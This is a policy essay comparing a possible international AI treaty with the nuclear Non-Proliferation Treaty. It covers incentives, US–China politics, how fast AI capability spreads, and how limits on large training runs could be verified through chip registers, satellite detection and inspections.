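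Inspection under Article III would also look odd if the main danger of AI is that a leading developer loses control of a system. The IAEA inspects the countries without nuclear weapons because the treaty exists to stop them from getting any. A similar agency for AI would inspect data centres in Brazil but not in Virginia. The NPT model is therefore much better suited to stopping dangerous AI from spreading than to stopping the leading developers from building something they cannot control.

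### What would the others receive?

Arms control agreements often reward countries for taking part. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, notes that the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and that the body overseeing the chemical weapons ban supports peaceful chemistry. It suggests that an AI agreement could similarly share safe AI applications. Holders might offer medical or agricultural models, cheap computing time or help in training local engineers.

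The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Dane Swango, whose research Cameron summarises, found that joining the NPT was less closely linked to getting civil nuclear help than people commonly assume. Members could keep working with countries outside the treaty, and Washington was reluctant to cut off important holdouts such as Brazil.

Some of the promised benefits also turned out to be worthless. Article V offered non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use to dig canals and reservoirs. The United States carried out 27 tests to study the idea but never put it into practice, according to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*. The Soviet Union used some of its 122 explosions for civil purposes, such as putting out gas well fires. An AI treaty that promised access to a particular kind of model could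 be out of date much sooner.

AI holders would also be offering something many countries can already get. A government that can download a good open model has little reason to give up its freedom of action for a slightly better one. The holders could make their offer more valuable by restricting what everyone else can download, but other governments would probably see that as a threat.

If Harries is right, the more important benefit is security. Pakistan would not join the NPT without India, and Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil did, so each government evidently cared about what its neighbours were giving up. A government might accept limits on its own AI if the same limits stopped a hostile neighbour from acquiring an automated hacking system. It would probably also want protection from the countries that already had such systems. During the NPT negotiations, American officials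 debated whether to promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none. The counterpart would be a promise not to use AI to attack the power grids or hospitals of countries that had accepted the limits, and perhaps to help those countries defend them.

The United States and China would give up more by making that promise than by providing medical software, because both value their ability to operate in other countries' networks. The promise would also be hard to enforce, since a victim often cannot prove who attacked it.

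Holders would also need some equivalent of Article VI. They could promise to slow their own race, but an American administration that wants to keep its lead is unlikely to agree. A narrower commitment would be more believable, such as giving the other members a vote on safety standards or publishing safety test results by a fixed date each year.

### Would China accept an American lead?

The NPT did not itself preserve any country's lead among the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI treaty that recognised both the United States and China as holders and left them free to build would not preserve either country's lead, so China would have less to fear from it than from a cap on training.

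Chip exports would be harder to settle. The NPT's export conditions apply to sales to non-nuclear states, so if the United States recognised China as a holder of AI, China would ask why American rules still kept advanced chips from it. Washington could correctly reply that the NPT never obliged it to help China build better bombs. But AI chips are also the basis of an ordinary industry, and Beijing might well refuse to police the spread of AI for a government that was restricting China's chip supply. Classing China as a non-holder instead would leave the two governments with nothing to discuss.

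China also has a political reason to hesitate. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI governance in July 2025 and proposed a new international body. China presents itself as a champion of developing countries' access to AI. Joining a closed club would put it in the position of the nuclear powers it called "very haughty" in 1964.

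Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it seemed to preserve an American lead. An international authority would have controlled the world's uranium and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop developing one. Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", because he understood that Truman would not give up America's.

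In a 2025 RAND report covered in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this failure with the NPT, which they trace to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and why restraint would benefit them all.

Nuti gives a similar account of the 1960s. While the United States was largely safe from Soviet attack, it could share nuclear weapons with allies to strengthen NATO without much risk to itself. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an ally's control of nuclear weapons became a danger to Americans themselves, and preventing war became more important than pleasing allies. Coe and Vaynman place more emphasis on the trouble that France caused the United States, and China the Soviet Union, after getting the bomb. Nuti doubts that this was the main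 cause, because Moscow's chief worry was Germany.

The contrast between 1946 and 1968 may have another explanation, though. The Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, while the NPT let both superpowers keep all their weapons and put most of the burden on other countries. Moscow might have rejected the first and accepted the second even if vulnerability had never changed. The superpowers also had some cooperation before the change that Nuti describes. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich notes in the same forum that both took part in creating the IAEA in the 1950s.

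The two explanations lead to different predictions for AI. If mutual vulnerability was essential, an agreement may have to wait until each government believes that the other's AI, or an accident with its own, could do it unacceptable harm. If the distribution of the burden mattered more, the United States and China could agree fairly soon on limits for third parties but would be no closer to limits on themselves. Two cases that differ in so many ways are not enough to show which explanation is right, and both conditions may have helped.

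### The shared interest in third parties

The United States and China are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, would not end that vulnerability. He thinks it could, however, put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. If he is right, both countries have a reason to fear what others might do with it.

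During the Cold War, such an interest led two rivals to share intelligence. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. In War on the Rocks, William Potter and Sarah Bidgood write that they believe Moscow knew where to look because of a spy in the South African navy, and so risked exposing that source by sharing the information. Washington confirmed the report with its own satellites and put pressure on South Africa, even though it was siding with South African forces against Cuban and Soviet troops in Angola. The preparations then stopped. According to NTI, the superpowers' own nuclear negotiations had temporarily stalled at the time.

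South Africa still built six bombs, so the cooperation delayed an open test but did not end the programme. The superpowers were also less helpful when the country seeking the bomb was a friend. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, said Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme "for the time being".

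Terrorists and criminals are therefore an easy test for the United States and China, since neither counts them as allies. An agreement to keep powerful models from such groups, of the kind Bessent described in May 2026, would be useful but would do much less than the NPT, which also restrained friendly governments. The non-proliferation promise in the Shenzhen declaration shows that the old interest in non-proliferation survives, at least in official statements. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in January 2026 that nuclear cooperation still serves all three powers, even though much of it has collapsed.

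Stronger evidence would be a decision that put one of the governments at a disadvantage. China could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that gave expert help with biological weapons, even though American competitors would benefit. The United States could warn China about a weakness in Chinese systems that criminals were about to exploit, and so lose the chance to exploit it itself. Either could share intelligence about a dangerous AI project at the risk of exposing its source, as Moscow did with nuclear intelligence in 1977.

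The hardest test of the two countries' shared interest would be a project run by one of their partners. If Beijing refused to supply chips to a friendly government that was building automated cyber weapons, or Washington refused to supply them to an ally doing the same, the shared interest would have outweighed an ordinary strategic advantage. Neither has publicly refused a partner in this way at the other's request.

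## How many states can hold advanced AI

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The number with advanced AI could be one, two or nearly every state in the world, depending on what counts as having it.

A country may have a company that trains frontier models, or one that can match the best models of a year ago. It may only be able to run a model that someone else trained, or its officials may pay to use a foreign company's model over the internet.

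| What the country can do | How many can do it in late 2026 | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | One, or two if a lag of several months still counts | Very large data centres and leading researchers |
| Train a model as good as last year's best | Two have shown they can; others could afford the chips | A thousand or more advanced chips and a skilled team |
| Run a copied or open-weight model | Nearly all | Anything from a good home computer to a server with several AI chips |
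| Use a model over the internet | Most | An account that the company is willing to keep open |

### Who holds AI today

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. Its *AI software progress* lists the three leading scores in September 2026 as 166, 164 and 162, all for models from the US companies OpenAI or Anthropic. By a strict definition, then, only the United States can train frontier models.

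China is not far behind. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored almost 152 on the same index. Epoch AI lists an American model that passed that score five months earlier, and the best American model had reached 159 by the end of April.

Even this short list depends on how one assigns companies to countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Epoch AI lists its models as American. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared 47 countries and territories and found many such mismatches. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but found only one in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. They warn that neither kind of connection proves government control.

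China can clearly match last year's frontier, since it trails by months. Whether anyone else could is less certain. In August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. But many governments could afford the hardware for a single training run. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Training it took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At the chip speed that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do that in about nine weeks, and they would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices. The bigger obstacles are getting good data, chips for experiments and failed attempts, and researchers who know what to try, which probably explains why so few have succeeded.

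Almost any government can run an open-weight model. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), found a similar gap of 3.4 months in June using a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October. The same page cites a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

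These gaps may be larger than they look. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores. Even if the true lag is eight months rather than four, it is short compared with the time governments need to negotiate a treaty.

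Using a model over the internet is the weakest way of holding one, because the company running it can watch its customers and cut them off. Most countries have this access, though leading American companies do not officially serve some, including China.

### Why AI might spread further than the bomb

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. The simplest evidence for their view is that model weights can be copied. When a company publishes a model's weights, every country can get them the same day, and the model may be useful for attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build working attacks from fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which a small intelligence service or a criminal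 gang could easily afford.

Ideas spread too, though less completely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI research is becoming more geographically distributed and that China now leads in publications and citations. The leading companies keep many of their newest methods secret, but rivals learn a good deal just from knowing that something is possible.

A developer can also train a model on a finished model's answers, which is called distillation. Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of the model it imitated but needed only about 3 per cent as much compute to train. Protecting a model's weights does not prevent distillation, but distillation is much more useful for catching up with other developers than for overtaking them.

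Finally, the cost of a given level of AI ability is falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the price of running a model with a fixed level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms, cheaper hardware and competition all contributed. A government that could not afford to run last year's best model for thousands of officials may be able to afford it this year.

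The threshold used in nuclear safeguards, by contrast, has not fallen each year as scientists published more papers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. If that figure had fallen threefold a year, inspectors who began by looking for 25 kilograms would be looking for 250 grams after about four years.

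Making a bomb did become easier, because centrifuges use far less electricity than the gaseous diffusion plants that enriched uranium for the early nuclear powers, and they are easier to hide. But that was one large improvement over decades, and a bomb-maker still needed kilograms of fissile material.

### How long a small country would need

If the compute needed for any fixed ability falls threefold each year, a country with 1 per cent of the compute that went into today's best model would reach today's frontier in about 4.2 years without buying another chip. That is how long the requirement would take to fall a hundredfold. In general, a country with a share *s* of the necessary compute waits ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln(*r*) years if the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, which in this example is ln(100) ÷ ln(3).

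A threefold fall is a common but probably conservative estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, including one from Gundlach and colleagues, all between about threefold and fourfold. Ho thinks the true figure is higher once you include better data and the later stages of training. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, which is closer to what matters to a latecomer.

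| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Wait for a country with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 2.0 years |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 1.1 years |

Ho found published estimates for the main stage of training ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The lowest would mean a wait of 48 years and the highest a wait of ten months, a range too wide to be much help to a negotiator.

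Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, an American model, show why the estimates vary so much. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 less than seven months later, with about 1 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Taken at face value, that is far faster progress than anything in the table, but a comparison of two models cannot separate better methods from imitation or from one developer's inefficiency. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Grok 4 may have used compute inefficiently, since GPT-5 beat it a month later with about an eighth as much. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, may also have learned from other companies' models.

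The formula leaves out two complications. First, some improvements help big developers more than small ones. Ho describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If recent improvements work the same way, rates measured near the frontier are too high for a country with 1 per cent of the compute.

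Distillation, by contrast, could let more states hold advanced AI. DistilBERT imitated a model much smaller than today's frontier models using 3 per cent of the original compute. If the same were possible with a frontier model, a country with 1 per cent of the original compute would need only one more threefold improvement. At a rate of threefold a year, it would wait one year instead of four.

By the time the country reaches today's frontier, the leaders will have moved further ahead. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the leaders' training runs grew at that rate and methods improved threefold a year, their effective training compute, which combines the two, would grow 7.5-fold a year. After 4.2 years it would be more than 4,000 times today's level.

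If the small country's chips also multiplied 2.5-fold a year, it would reach today's frontier sooner, in about 2.3 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 7.5), but it would always be 2.3 years behind the current frontier. So the number of countries with any given ability can keep rising while the number at the frontier stays the same.

### Why the frontier has stayed with two countries

The opposing case starts with chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare with uranium. Ownership of AI compute is concentrated and becoming more so. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese website yam News reported. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta,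 Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The supply chain is narrower still. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and mostly to designs by one American company, Nvidia. Horowitz and Kahn accept this but expect the concentration to be temporary.

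China's difficulties suggest that "temporary" could mean a long time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia, full of Huawei's own chips, has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in the same region, possibly used by ByteDance, with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, or about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

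Huawei is not about to close the gap either. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Chinese developers have therefore relied heavily on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. Other developers rent chips abroad. In November 2026, The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips. The American rule of that month targets this kind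 of access.

Money may be a further limit. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Interconnects expected Chinese developers of open models to be the first to run short of funds, possibly before the end of 2026. Other countries depend on these developers for their best open models, so the argument that AI spreads easily depends largely on a few companies in Hangzhou and Beijing being willing to give away models that are expensive to develop.

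Chips also determine how much a country can do with a model once it has one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that national power will depend on the number of chips as well as the quality of the AI. A country with one server can ask an open model for advice, while one with a million chips can run huge numbers of copies to look for flaws in its rivals' software.

Yet China's shortage of chips has delayed it surprisingly little. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. Under the earlier assumptions about growth, that should put it about 12 months behind if methods improve threefold a year, and about 7 months behind if they improve tenfold. The best open models, most of them Chinese, have been 4 to 7 months behind on public tests. That fits the faster rate better, although distillation or test scores that overstate the models' ability could also account for it, and national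 totals are a poor guide to how much compute one company puts into one model.

Both sides are therefore partly right, because chips limit the frontier to very few actors but the lead they give seems to be short. A middle-sized country could also afford the 1 per cent in the example. A hundredth of Colossus 2 would be about 12,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost around $900 million at Epoch AI's estimated price per unit for Horinger.

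### What this means for different agreements

If only the United States and China held advanced AI, a bilateral agreement to stop the largest training runs would be conceivable, because no other state would need to sign it. The two governments would have to restrain more than the best-known companies, though, since most AI compute is probably held outside the frontier developers, according to Epoch AI.

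The table of waiting times also shows roughly how long such a limit would last. If the two countries froze their training while research continued elsewhere, a country with 1 per cent of the frontier's compute could reach the frozen level in 1.2 to 6.6 years, on Ho's range. If the ban on efficiency research in MIRI's draft failed and the compute required fell 60-fold a year, it would take little more than a year of progress before an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could train a model with the banned ability in a week. At the threefold rate, it would take about four years to reach that point.

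A non-proliferation treaty could protect only abilities beyond those of the best published model, because the states that hold advanced AI cannot withhold what others have already downloaded. While companies keep publishing models, those states have the newest abilities to themselves for about four to seven months, or perhaps twice that if public tests understate their lead.

The United States and China could lengthen that period, because their companies make nearly all the leading open models. If the two governments stopped publication of the most capable models and prevented theft and distillation, other countries would have to train their own, and the delay would be closer to the years in the table. Those conditions are hard to meet, but this is one of the few measures by which two governments could significantly affect how many states hold a new ability.

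It is harder to keep such abilities from criminals and terrorists, the aim Bessent described in May 2026, because they need only download a model. In October the best open model scored about as well on hacking as the best closed models had in March or April, around the time Anthropic released Mythos. The open model may not equal Mythos, but its score suggests that an agreement to keep such abilities from non-state actors would have to take effect within months of their appearance.

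**Rules about use.** A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons has to include every nuclear-armed state, even if only a few can train a frontier model. Any of the nine could build an open model into its warning system, and an older model might be more dangerous there than a new one because it makes more mistakes.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most useful number would be the lag between closed and open models in dangerous abilities such as hacking and biology, measured every few months with private tests. Averages over general tests can hide differences in that lag, as the existing estimates of four months and of six or seven already show. If the lag in hacking stays near six months, a treaty that aims only to keep new abilities from spreading would achieve little. If it grows to two years because chip controls and lack of money slow Chinese developers,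 Horowitz and Kahn's argument will look weaker.

Researchers could also measure progress at small scale directly. They would train models with a fixed, modest amount of compute, using the methods and data of successive years, then repeat the training with a stronger model's answers added to the data. This would show how much of a latecomer's progress comes from distillation, which the leading companies can try to block, and how much from published methods, which nobody can withdraw. It might also narrow the very wide range of Ho's estimates.

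The size of China's chip stock is also highly uncertain. A Federal Reserve (2026) note treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so China's total at the end of 2025 could have been between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts, more than any single American site uses, ended up in China. The high figures would mean that China has kept up partly because it has more chips than Washington thought, and that enforcing the controls could slow it considerably, while the low figures would mean that China has managed with very few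 chips and that other states might too.

The last measurement is the number of countries, other than the United States and China, that have trained a model equal to the previous year's frontier without distilling someone else's. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts every model above 10²³ operations, but that threshold is too low here because such a model can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars to train. If companies in, say, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all met the higher standard within the next two years, a bilateral limit would not last long unless those countries joined it. If none met it despite being able to afford the chips, that would be good evidence that a lack of skill and experience holds countries back.

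## Whether an AI agreement could be verified

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thinks an AI agreement with China would be "impossible to verify". The opposing argument goes back to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) by Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University. The paper concluded that with enough preparation, governments could reduce the main difficulties to ones they had already managed with nuclear weapons. This conclusion covers only the training of AI on thousands of specialised chips, not how military officers use an AI system's advice.

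### How governments check nuclear agreements

The early US-Soviet limits on missiles relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Satellites photographed missile launchers, and radar tracked test flights. An international network of about 300 stations now monitors for nuclear tests by detecting the sound and shock waves of explosions and sampling the air for radioactive particles.

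Later treaties also required each side to declare how many weapons it had, of what type and where. Inspectors visited to check, often with only a tape measure, but sometimes they needed a better instrument. The SS-20 missile, which the 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

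Even false declarations are useful, because a government that has to lie in detail is easier to catch. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA described the discrepancy in a report that concluded Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

The IAEA's main method is accounting. States report how much uranium and plutonium each civil site holds. Inspectors then count and weigh the containers, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material since the last visit. At a suspicious site, inspectors may wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up stray nuclear particles.

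Baker found no known major failure by the strongest verification system of each kind. That is encouraging, but he knew of only a few serious attempts to cheat these systems, and nobody can count any that succeeded in secret. Weaker systems did fail. Early IAEA inspectors focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments responded by giving the IAEA much wider powers, but it still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

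Baker expects secrecy, cost and the lack of any precedent to be obstacles to verifying an AI agreement, but for each he points to something comparable that governments accepted for nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. He roughly calculates that inspecting data centres would directly cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, so he wants governments to start with an incomplete system for AI that they could extend quickly. They would also need a way to check chips without exposing the data on them. Neither the initial system nor a way to check chips like this existed in 2023. Baker also admits that governments cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, so they would probably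 tolerate less intrusion.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

Two later papers make practical proposals based on this argument. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, estimates how long each verification method would take to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), looks for combinations of methods in which one would catch cheating that another missed.

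**Locating the chips** would be the first step. Owners would register every AI chip, and inspectors would visit data centres to check a random sample of serial numbers. If a company declares 29,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved 290 of them elsewhere, inspectors who ask to see 300 chips chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has moved 2,900 chips, a sample of 30 gives about the same chance. Cameras and guarded exits would deter owners from moving chips between visits. There is a precedent for this kind of monitoring in American and Soviet inspectors, who once lived beside each other's missile factories and checked what came out.

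New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

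Chips might eventually report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. The weak point is the secret digital key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

**Monitoring the data centre** means finding out whether known chips are training a large model or only running one. Training spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange large numerical updates. Chips answering questions need to send and receive little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The company could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model. Scher and Thiergart consider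 this one of the most promising methods because it uses existing equipment and inspectors never see any code. However, it might prevent companies from generating images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it.

Measuring electricity use would be less intrusive but easier to fool. A government could disguise training as ordinary use by running it about 20 per cent slower, a delay that would matter little to a state determined to cheat.

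**Checking declared work** would show what the chips had done. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code. Inspectors would pick a few of these intervals at random, repeat the training on computers that both governments trusted, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. They would then add up the chip time used by the confirmed work and check whether the time left over was enough for a forbidden run.

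The count of operations has to be very accurate if the limit on training runs is low. Developers often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might legitimately take 1.5 × 10²⁵. If inspectors could not tell this repetition from secret training, the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations could hide a run five times the size of the largest one that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

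Baker and colleagues suggest gathering some of the evidence from devices attached to the chips, such as taps on the network cables, or from security features inside the chips. Built-in features could give the clearest view, but their record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million of Nvidia's H100s would cost about $120 billion. Chinese officials would also have to trust the security features of American-designed chips. Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both governments could examine a simple design together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic, but the design is still only schematic, and it would not reveal undeclared chips.

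**Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence** need the least new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it is labour-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could also interview staff, and governments could reward and protect employees who report cheating. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would involve many potential informants.

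It is unclear how well whistleblowing would work in practice. A government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and the team could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. An engineer in China would take an enormous risk by talking to American inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, so that a whistleblower would not stand out by asking for one.

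| Method | Estimated time before governments could use it |
|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Under a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under a year |
| Power and network measurements, calibrated by letting inspectors see the code briefly | Under two years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices added to existing chips | One to three years |
| Chips that report their location | Two to four years |
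| Repeating samples of declared work | One to five years |
| New chips with stronger built-in security | Two to five years |

These estimates come from Scher and Thiergart and assume that the work is under way. In early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, most of the specific technical problems were getting little or no attention. They found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading family of monitoring devices, a tiny fraction of the cost of the chips the devices would monitor.

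### How large a training run has to be before others can see it

Belfield's proposed AI agency would regulate training runs above 10²⁶ operations, so a run of that size is a useful test. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 40 megawatts.

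Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find AI data centres above about 10 megawatts. Their cooling equipment makes them recognisable. A site with 10,000 H100s might occupy only 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers, which very few ordinary buildings of that size have. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine them all.

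A run a hundred times smaller, at 10²⁴ operations, takes about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, and could be hidden in an ordinary building. Even a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling outside.

Under most proposed limits, the smallest banned training run would be either clearly large enough for satellites to find or clearly too small. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a fixed size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, and by the same arithmetic a training run of that size would need about 400 megawatts for 100 days. One sets it at 10²⁵, and MIRI's draft sets it at 10²⁴. A government could probably detect a breach of the 10²⁷ limits from space, but it would have to know where the chips were to enforce the other two.

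A patient cheat could also stay below 10 megawatts. About 7,000 chips would use that much power and could complete the 10²⁶ run in 13 months. If training over long distances became efficient enough, the cheat could instead divide the work between five buildings using eight megawatts each. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers responses such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. It acknowledges that skilled opponents might evade detection by the providers, and that monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive.

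AI development will become easier to hide as it needs less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that requires a 40-megawatt site today will require a 0.4-megawatt site in a little over four years. More efficient chips would shorten that time. Satellite monitoring could therefore support an agreement for a few years while governments built a chip register, but it could not replace the register.

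The 10-megawatt figure is also uncertain. It rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide 10,000 chips and perhaps, with difficulty, as many as 100,000. Some of the million untraced chips could already be at hidden sites, and 3 per cent of the million would be enough for the 10²⁶ run.

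Governments might even build data centers under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy such sites would be to detect. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build them, so an informant would be more likely to expose the project.

### Software, secrets and human control

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, raise a technical objection to verification. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do something harmful. Inspectors could measure the heat chips give off and the electricity they use, but two models trained on the same chips for the same time may differ greatly in what they can do. Counting chips therefore helps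 only if the size of a training run is a reasonable guide to how dangerous the model is.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Governments and private companies both work in biology, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the technology has peaceful uses. AI shares these features, and software is even less tangible than a laboratory. But the comparison is less discouraging for large training runs than for military software, because large training runs need expensive chips that fewer than 20 factories make, and biologists don't depend on any similar component.

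Fujimoto and Benz still believe in arms control, and think AI researchers should help to lead it by defining forbidden abilities precisely enough to test for and by developing tamper-resistant ways to monitor computing power. They would apply this monitoring only to military AI, to avoid burdening civilian companies. They suspect that computing power is a better guide to risk in military systems than elsewhere, and propose experiments to test this. There is reason to doubt it, because, as Baker and colleagues note, a small model may often be enough for a narrow military task, and an army could also adapt a large civilian model. Fujimoto and Benz make a good case for doing the research, but they do not yet show that limits on military AI can be verified.

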